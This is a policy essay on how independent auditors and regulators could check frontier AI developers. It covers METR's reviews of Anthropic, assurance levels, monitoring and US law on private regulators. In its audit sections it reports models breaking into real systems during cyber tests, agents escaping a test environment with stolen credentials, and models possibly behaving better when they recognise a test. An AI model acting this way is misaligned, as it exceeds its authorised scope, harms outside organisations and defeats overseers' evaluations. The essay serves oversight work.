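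Whoever pays for test equipment may also influence the standard, because the difficulty of the questions affects what a pass means. Suppose neutral experts decide that a model fails if it correctly answers more than half of the questions in a pathogen test. If engineers working with industry money then write very obscure questions, even with no bad intentions, a dangerous model could score 40% and pass. The neutral funders should therefore pay for the questions and the pass mark as well, and leave industry to pay for the computers, software and secure rooms.

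## Carrying out the audit and monitoring between audits

An audit report is only as good as the evidence behind it, whoever pays the auditor. In 2025 and 2026, METR published several checks of Anthropic's models and risk reports. METR had different access each time, so together they show fairly well what an outsider can learn about a frontier developer.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose Tarn, the fictional auditor, has to check Larkfield's claim that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. Tarn and Larkfield would first agree on which version of the model to test and with which safeguards, what result counts as a failure, and what Tarn may publish. They need to do this before anyone sees a result, because afterwards Larkfield would know which questions to leave out.

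Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers. The criteria would come from the company's safety policy, any applicable regulations and industry best practice. A full audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. It would also cover the company as a whole, since a model can pass every test and still do damage if the company lets it run unsupervised on its own servers.

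Once Tarn has access, its biologists test the model with their own questions. Their colleagues compare Larkfield's published scores with the raw results, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, and interview staff without managers present. Comparing summaries with raw data is tedious, but it uncovers mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI that automates research, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also criticised the survey for its small sample and coarse questions.

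METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. An audit report should assess a developer's conclusion separately from the developer's case for it, because a developer that reaches the right answer by a bad method may get the next one wrong.

Tarn then sends Larkfield a draft to check for factual errors. This can easily become a negotiation over the conclusions. METR handled this well in the February case by publishing its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections. It explained the differences in an appendix and advised people to read the original. Readers could therefore see which problems Anthropic fixed only after METR pointed them out.

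Brundage and colleagues propose that every final report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. Some months later, the auditor should rerun the tests that the company failed, instead of accepting a memo saying the problem is fixed. It should also repeat a few tests that the company passed, in case the fix broke something else.

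### What each kind of access can show

| What the auditor can use | What it can conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That a particular failure exists | Abilities behind the safeguards, and models not on sale |
| The internal model, with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | Roughly what the model can do, before release | A stronger model, or a developer that ignores its own procedures |
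| Staff and records | Whether the developer's account matches what its employees did | Records that the developer forged or destroyed |

A tester with access only to the public product can prove that a model is unsafe but can't come close to proving that it is safe. If Larkfield's chatbot refuses to discuss pathogens, Tarn cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter is blocking the answer. This matters because someone may find a way around a filter.

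Testing a model without its safeguards can reveal problems with its conduct that the test was not designed to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of hacking ability in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

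Access to a model is often brief. METR (2026) had ten business days for its check of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests itself. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. The check is useful as a second opinion on the figures Anthropic provided, but it could hardly have revealed any that Anthropic left out.

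Staff and records are the best source for that. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. A company can also find problems while gathering records for an auditor, before the auditor reads them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff collecting material for METR found transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

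### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can speak to | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | A particular system | Yes; the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | Risks across the company too | Nearly; the proposed goal for the leading developers |
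| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with more claims checked directly | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | Whether significant deception has taken place | No |

In the bioweapon case, Tarn might begin by accepting Larkfield's word that the model it tested is the one on sale, which would fit AAL-1. Reading the training and release records and questioning the engineers would move the audit towards AAL-2. Larkfield could arrange this now by giving Tarn more time and documents.

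The next step is much harder because the records all come from Larkfield. To find out whether Larkfield is hiding a stronger model, Tarn might need to measure how much computing Larkfield's data centres use and account for all of it. For AAL-4, those measurements would have to be reliable even if Larkfield's engineers tried to falsify them. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make the top two levels practical. Until those levels are practical, auditors should acknowledge that a determined developer could fool them.

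### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, which means roughly that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Among them are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

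METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

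METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because it judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on their training or on Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The report's internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

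METR therefore could not rule out that the models were misaligned. No one working only from the report could have ruled out that Anthropic had overlooked something either, as it had with the fourth break-in.

METR agreed because the models were not very capable, and that reason will also stop applying as models improve. A finding that safeguards work, by contrast, could carry over to a stronger model with the same safeguards. Capability is getting hard to measure, too. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, 38 of its hardest software tasks, and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do from those tests alone. METR's judgement in October was reasonable, but it rested on other evidence that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend.

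### More access, more redaction

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an approach in which evaluators see material that the company cannot make public and publish reasoned conclusions about it. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the six-person team has company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

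METR's first findings from a high-access assessment came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This is a more pointed disagreement than a finding that the evidence is inadequate, and METR needed extensive non-public data to reach it.

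However, the public did not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from a companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

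Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would be valuable to a rival. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second auditor or a government office could check that judgement without revealing anything more to competitors, by reading the full version and publishing a short statement on whether it would have reached the same conclusion.

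Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

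Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's findings since then are evidence against the idea that it would simply go along with its host. The point about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic granted access voluntarily and can withdraw it, perhaps just when an auditor's findings become awkward. A statutory right of access would fix this. To a lesser extent, so would a contract requiring the developer to give public notice before ending an audit.

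### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and one of the disputed matters was contact with an outside evaluator.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

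OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The company said that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not go into detail.

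The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR but gave no more details, and that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

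Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Even if OpenAI had a legitimate complaint about confidential information, an employee who reads about the case might decide to tell an auditor as little as possible, and the auditor would not know what it had missed.

An audit agreement could prevent much of this confusion by listing what staff may discuss, naming a person to rule quickly on doubtful cases, and letting employees speak to the auditor without a manager present. It could also require the developer to tell the auditor whenever it dismisses or disciplines someone the auditor has interviewed. The auditor could not reverse the decision, but it could ask why and mention the matter in its report.

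### Why a certificate goes stale

METR published its October review 97 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, which the report did not cover, and METR had already done its brief check of Mythos 5.1. Other audits have had similar delays. METR assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and published the results on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. METR is careful to state these dates, but a company that advertised itself as "audited by METR" might leave them out.

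A certificate can also become outdated when a developer changes how an existing model is deployed. Suppose Tarn certifies Larkfield's model in May on the understanding that it has no access to the web and that a filter checks every conversation. In June Larkfield lets the model browse, and in July it relaxes the filter because customers have complained about refusals. The certificate no longer describes the product accurately, even though the model is the same one Tarn tested.

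Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Under that rule, Larkfield's certificate would have lapsed the day Larkfield switched on browsing, whatever its expiry date. But someone has to notice the change, and Larkfield has little reason to draw attention to it.

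### Watching the industry between audits

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent monitoring for things that change faster. Auditors would closely review a company's governance and safety culture at regular intervals, do an extra review after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour and settings continuously. For Larkfield, the software might put the same few hundred questions to the model every night and alert Tarn if the answers changed sharply.

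Anthropic's August report disclosed, in its section on known chemical and biological weapons, an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Yearly paperwork can miss such a gap, because an auditor who read the safety policy during those months would have learned only that the filter existed. Sending the filter a few test requests every week would probably have revealed the gap much sooner.

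Incident reports are the simplest form of monitoring, and some states already require them. California's frontier-model law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's gives them 72 hours. But the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January and its staff found it in August, so no such deadline would have led to its discovery sooner.

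Auditors therefore need to check how a developer looks for incidents. After its first scan proved incomplete, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. It was thorough, but Anthropic used one of its own models to judge the others and did not closely examine the 98% of transcripts that the first stage did not flag. Tarn could review a random sample of a few thousand of those with a different company's model.

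Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to monitor because no customer sees them. Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July was one of these. The company called it "Model 2", judged it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and chose to cover it in the risk report. Large developers must give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they do these assessments themselves. An auditor should at least receive a list of every model above an agreed size or capability, with the date staff began using it.

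Some problems become visible only when someone compares several developers. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that the same outside partner had built and misconfigured. If that partner also built tests for other companies, an auditor with several clients could warn them at once, whereas each company would see only its own accident. METR's study of the four companies is an early attempt at such a comparison. A single body, or a clearinghouse that received every audit report, could compare developers routinely and publish trends without naming companies.

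### What government should test

Government has knowledge that no private auditor should have, such as which steps in making a weapon are hardest. In 2025, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI and asked it to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Private auditors are better placed to check a company's claims and practices, which takes months of reading records and interviewing staff but seldom requires classified information.

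In the bioweapon case, CAISI would test whether the model can help someone get past a difficult step. Tarn would check that the model CAISI tested is the one Larkfield released, that Larkfield added the safeguards it promised, and that nobody pressured the staff who ran the internal tests. Neither could do the other's work well. Their work will sometimes overlap, as AISI found when a test of hacking skill revealed misbehaviour. Government testers should be able to hand such findings to the auditor, who can check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere in the company.

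June's executive order calls for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Conner's analysis for Lawfare. Thirty days is about 21 working days, twice what METR had for Mythos 5.1. That is probably enough time for a set of prepared tests, but it is too short for a full audit, which would have to begin while the developer was still training the model.

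Because the framework is unpublished, auditors don't know which risks the government tests for. Two auditors might repeat the same cyber tests while each assumes someone else is covering pathogens. Customers don't know whether a model that went through the process passed anything. The government could publish the list of risks, the agency responsible for each and the rules for reporting results, while keeping the test questions secret.

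### Clearances, classified findings and stolen models

An auditor without a security clearance cannot read a classified result. Clearances often take months and are generally closed to foreign citizens, who include many of the best machine-learning researchers. Clearing an entire audit firm would therefore be impractical. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Two or three cleared people at each firm could handle classified material in the same way.

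Their colleagues would still have to write a report. Suppose CAISI finds that Larkfield's model supplies a step that would-be attackers usually get wrong. Telling everyone at Tarn which step it is would spread the secret, but if nobody there were told, Tarn might certify the model. Officials could instead issue an unclassified notice giving the version they tested, the date, whether it passed, and what kind of safeguard it needs. Tarn could then check that Larkfield had installed the safeguard.

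Government officials have already used their expertise to improve a commercial AI product without making what they knew public. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, worked with Anthropic on a classifier that separates harmless questions about nuclear technology from worrying ones. Anthropic announced the project in 2025.

Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to fail a model for bad reasons, because the developer cannot respond to evidence it has not seen. At least one person outside the agency with a security clearance, perhaps from the audit firm, should be able to read the classified result and say whether it supports the notice.

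Auditors could also make a model easier to steal, because each outside firm that held a copy of its weights (its trained parameters) would give thieves another place to break in. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Auditors can avoid holding a copy by working on the developer's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and putting questions to the model without being able to download it.

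The drawback is that the developer can then watch what the auditors are looking at, and could give them a tamer model than the one it uses. A digital fingerprint would help detect such a switch. The auditor runs a standard calculation on the weights to produce a short code, then repeats it later on the model in use. If the codes differ, the models are different. But the calculation runs on the developer's computers, so this catches mistakes more reliably than fraud, and an auditor aiming for AAL-4 would need hardware it could trust.

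### Measuring what nobody yet knows how to measure

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Auditors can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work and by comparing the results with records of real use, but they cannot be sure they have removed it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

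Rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs. The chance that it does so at least once in 43 runs, the number in AISI's test, is

1 − 0.999⁴³ ≈ 4%.

The test would therefore miss the problem 96% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor would need about 3,000 runs. That may be practical for a short test, but not for one in which the model works for days and an expert has to read the result. But a company that runs the model a million times a day would have about 1,000 failures daily.

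By the same calculation, even if the model had behaved perfectly in all 43 runs, the result would still have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 6.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the runs are independent and resemble real use.

Auditors can address some of this by reporting results plainly. Tarn should write "no failures in 43 runs, which could still mean a failure rate of up to one in 15" instead of "the model passed". It should also decide in advance what evidence would change its mind, so that it cannot explain away a bad score. Auditors also need harder tests. METR wrote in June that it would need many more difficult tasks to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities through testing alone, and developers were already training its successors.

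## Giving findings force within the law

Suppose that a week before Larkfield plans to release a new model, Tarn, the fictional auditor, finds that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Tarn and Larkfield had agreed beforehand that this would count as a failure. Larkfield could still release the model under the White House accord, which creates no regulatory requirement. Someone needs legal power to stop the release, and US law allows private bodies to test a model much more readily than it allows them to keep one off the market.

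### A failed test in the week before release

| Consequence | Who could order it | What the order would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The auditor | A contract or statute that lets it publish |
| Extra testing | An SRO or its supervisor | A rule that the supervisor has approved |
| Required fixes | An SRO or its supervisor; a hired auditor can only recommend them | The same |
| Loss of government contracts | The agencies that buy the model | Purchasing rules |
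| Fine | An SRO for small sums; the supervisor or a court for large ones | A statute, and proof that the developer broke a rule |
| Blocked release | The supervisor or a court; an SRO only with prompt government review | A statute |

Publication is the only one of these measures that a hired auditor could carry out alone, but it may come too late to influence a release. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, Larkfield would have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of Tarn's report, so the model could have been on sale for about three weeks by then. Legislators who want publication to influence releases should require notice of a failed test within a day or two, even if the notice gives only the version, the test and the result.

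An SRO could order extra testing or closer monitoring. Thomas would send disputes over the SRO's findings to a settlement process aimed at fixing the problem, and keep formal hearings for the few that don't settle. Larkfield would probably agree to add a filter and retake the test, since that would be quicker than arguing. If it kept disputing the finding, it could appeal to the SRO's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

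The president could make government purchases depend on audits without waiting for Congress. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulation, recommends that federal officials strengthen private rules by linking benchmarks to procurement. An audit condition would worry a developer with large defence contracts but hardly affect one that sells mostly to consumers.

Building a model that fails a test is not in itself an offence, so Larkfield could be fined only if it broke a rule, for example by releasing the model before fixing it. The fine also has to be large enough to matter. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer its audit requirement covers.

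The remaining option is to block the release. Thomas's July plan would leave that power, along with large fines, mainly to the supervisor. He doesn't say whether Larkfield could sell the model while it appealed. Allowing sales would put the public at risk if the finding was correct, while blocking them would hurt Larkfield if it was mistaken. Frazier would have Congress set deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a model can go on sale with temporary safeguards. If a model fails a pathogen test, the hold should probably stay in place during the appeal, as long as a government official must confirm it within days.

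### Why a private body needs a government superior

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give either power to a private group that no public official controls.

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton recounts the doctrine's history in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), a Sixth Circuit appeals decision about horse racing. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers set wages and control other companies' businesses. Congress then gave a federal commission the power to approve, reject or change the producers' price proposals, and the Court accepted this arrangement in 1940. In 2025 the Court also accepted a private company's role in a telephone subsidy fund, because the company only recommended figures, which the Federal Communications Commission could revise before they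 took effect.

An AI body would do a great deal more than recommend figures. The closest cases concern FINRA and horse racing.

### Alpine and the power to expel

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned a brokerage, Alpine Securities, and ordered it to stop certain conduct. FINRA later accused Alpine of disobeying the order and tried to expel it through an expedited procedure. Alpine asked the courts to stop the case.

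In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion, but let the rest of the case continue. The court found that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA may not put a firm out of business on its own authority (Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024)). Yale Journal on Regulation's *DC Circuit Review* describes the ruling as narrow and says it avoided the larger questions about FINRA's power.

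The ruling still matters for AI, because an order to withhold a model could have much the same effect as expulsion. A start-up with one product might run out of money before the supervisor reviewed the order, while Google would have only one of its many products delayed. An SRO that wanted courts to uphold its decisions should therefore send any order that blocks a release to the supervisor for review before it takes effect. It should do the same with a refusal to certify if the law bars uncertified models from the market.

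### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of regulating doping and track safety, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law in November 2022. Before the end of the year, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the authority's rules.

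Three appeals courts have since accepted the authority's rule-making, but they still disagree about its enforcement powers. In June 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that Congress had unlawfully let the authority investigate, search, fine and sue without the FTC's permission. The FTC could overturn a fine later, but private investigators might already have searched someone's barn. In one case, investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months.

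Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts with radar guns stop drivers and issue tickets. He wrote that anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, even if the police reviewed every ticket afterwards.

The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Its judges thought it was enough that the FTC could review every penalty afresh, suspend it in the meantime and write rules to restrain the investigators. They also ruled against the challengers because striking down the whole law required showing that it had no lawful use. Sutton pointed out that the authority could penalize a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much without searching anything. Someone whose barn the authority had searched might have a stronger case.

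Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court in May to review this ruling, and the other side had until 28 August to respond, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). Until the Court settles what FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) calls an ongoing split, an AI body with the same powers might be lawful in Ohio but not in Texas.

The Fifth Circuit judges distinguished the authority from FINRA by the powers of each body's government supervisor. They declined to say whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

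| Can the supervisor... | SEC, over FINRA | FTC, over the racing authority | Supervisor in Thomas's AI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the private body's rules? | Yes | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, on listed subjects |
| Enforce the rules itself? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Review penalties? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove directors? | Yes, for cause | No | No |
| Withdraw recognition? | Yes | No | Not specified |

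Thomas's plan does much better than the racing statute. He gives the supervisor its own power to enforce the rules, partly because he expects courts to reject exclusive enforcement by the SRO. But he would let only the board remove its members, which is one of the features the Fifth Circuit held against the racing authority. Congress could let the supervisor remove a governor for proven misconduct, as the SEC can at FINRA. The board would lose a little independence, but the body would be considerably easier to defend.

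The industry seats create a separate due process risk. The racing authority also faced a claim that it violated due process by letting self-interested people regulate their competitors. It won largely because its statute keeps people with a financial interest in the horses off the board. Governors elected by AI developers would plainly have an interest in how the body treats rival developers. FINRA has operated with a similar conflict for decades, and the supervisor's control over the rules should reduce the risk, but the conflict is another reason to give industry few seats.

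### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For 90 years Congress could give some regulators a degree of independence by letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he had the power to do so, because officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. The majority left open whether this applies to the Federal Reserve.

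A president cannot fire the directors of a private non-profit, and Thomas concludes from this that a private board is now the best protection against policy changing with every election. But the nondelegation cases require the supervisor to have the last word, and the president controls the supervisor. In Larkfield's case, the president could fire the official who upheld the governors' decision to fail the model, and find one who would reverse it.

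A private board is therefore better at protecting findings than at protecting penalties. The supervisor could let Larkfield sell the model, but only by overruling a published test result. The embarrassment could deter some interference, provided that the statute lets the board publish without the supervisor's permission.

### The objection that nobody appointed FINRA

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, that an AI version of FINRA would be unconstitutional because FINRA is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

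1. Only the president and properly appointed officers may exercise real executive power.
2. FINRA exercises it, because it examines firms, enforces federal law and writes regulations.
3. FINRA's leaders did not get their jobs in a way that the Constitution's Appointments Clause allows, such as nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate.
4. FINRA therefore violates the Constitution, and so would a copy of it for AI.

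Thomas's safeguards are best understood as an answer to the second premise. If the supervisor approves and can amend every rule, and also hears appeals, the SRO is assisting the government instead of governing. This argument is fairly convincing for rules but less so for examinations, because an examiner who demands Larkfield's records is using power before the supervisor knows about the demand.

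The Fifth Circuit rejected the first premise for private bodies. Under a 1995 Supreme Court case about the passenger railway Amtrak, a corporation counts as part of the government if Congress created it by special law, for government purposes, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The racing authority began as an ordinary Delaware corporation and chooses its own directors, so the Appointments Clause does not cover those directors. The judges thought the nondelegation doctrine would stop Congress from using private companies to evade the clause.

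If that test survives, Congress should control an AI body's decisions closely but not choose its directors. Thomas's plan mostly does this, since the supervisor could veto a new governor but not appoint one. His suggestion that the statute might name the first independent governors is riskier than using a selection committee. By contrast, the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, and in a 2010 case the parties agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government.

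Morgan's view is not current law, but it has support. The Justice Department took a similar position in a 2007 opinion, though the Fifth Circuit said only the Supreme Court could adopt it. The Foundation has made the argument against FINRA in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026), written for the Cato Institute and dated 3 December, made the general case. If the Supreme Court agreed, Congress could make an AI body comply by having the president appoint its governors, but after *Slaughter* the president could also fire them.

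### The objection that control destroys speed

Frazier's warning that federal control would cost a private body its speed also has a constitutional form:

1. A private body that can refuse to certify a model can shut a company out of its market.
2. The Constitution allows this only under close public control.
3. Public control brings approvals, appeals and delays.
4. A single private body would therefore lose the speed that was the reason for creating it.

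The first two premises are sound, and *Alpine* supports them. The third is true of only some decisions. Frazier himself accepts that private experts can update technical standards continuously. But if a model fails on new questions when it would have passed the week before, Larkfield will argue that the SRO has made a new rule without approval. The supervisor could avoid most such disputes by approving the test's subject, method and pass mark in advance and letting the SRO replace the questions whenever it liked.

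Frazier proposes dividing the work by how coercive it is. Private bodies could do research, write standards, test and audit. They might also issue provisional certificates and recommend fixes. A federal agency would decide whether to compel disclosure, impose a penalty, suspend a model or exclude a developer, or would at least review such decisions promptly before they took effect.

This part of his argument is the most useful because it applies to every arrangement, not only to an SRO. If Tarn tests Larkfield's model and writes a report, it is doing what a private expert could do for any client. A statute that let Tarn demand files Larkfield wants to withhold would be different, because the Fifth Circuit counted subpoenas and searches as executive power. The law could give Tarn a right to request information and leave it to the supervisor to compel an answer. Licensed auditors fit this division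 more easily than an SRO does, as long as the government decides what consequences their reports have.

Frazier would also replace the single body with several. One for cyber risks would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services, while CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them. Each supervisor would know its subject. But all of the bodies would have to review Larkfield's general-purpose model, and no existing agency specialises in AI systems that escape human control. Frazier acknowledges that developers might also try to have their models reviewed by the most lenient body.

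### Competitors who agree on when to release

Antitrust law would limit developers even if no private body had government power. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats it as the main legal constraint on self-regulation in AI. Competitors may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses.

Six developers can probably share a pathogen test without breaking antitrust law if each decides for itself what to do about the score. If they agree that none of them will release a model that fails, they have agreed to keep products off the market, and US broadcasters found in 1982 that public benefit is a poor defence. The details of a standard can also create legal liability. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a maker of steel conduit that had helped to pack a standards meeting with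 new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Developers of closed models who voted for a test that open-weight models could not pass would risk a similar suit.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The case looks weak if the subscribers have only public statements, because courts require evidence of an actual agreement and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that would restrict them all. But defending even a weak case is expensive, and each company's lawyers will probably advise it to say less to the others.

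Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance is quicker than an exemption from Congress and easier to correct. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, as it did for the Media Rating Council. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. Only Congress can stop such suits, but developers could use an exemption to delay a price cut or squeeze out a rival while claiming to act for safety.

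Cybersecurity offers a precedent for using both guidance and a statutory exemption. In 2014 federal antitrust officials announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress added an exemption for such sharing. AI policy could follow the same order. Guidance would be enough for shared tests and incident reports. Congress could then exempt joint decisions to hold back a model, but only those that a government supervisor had approved individually. Thomas would put an exception for safety coordination in the statute that creates the SRO.

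Until Congress acts, he would rely on the Defense Production Act. It gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over actions they take under a voluntary national-defence agreement that the president sponsors. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate makers and distributors of medical supplies during the pandemic. The act would be well suited to tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not to tests for addictive chatbots. The government also could not use it to make any developer join.

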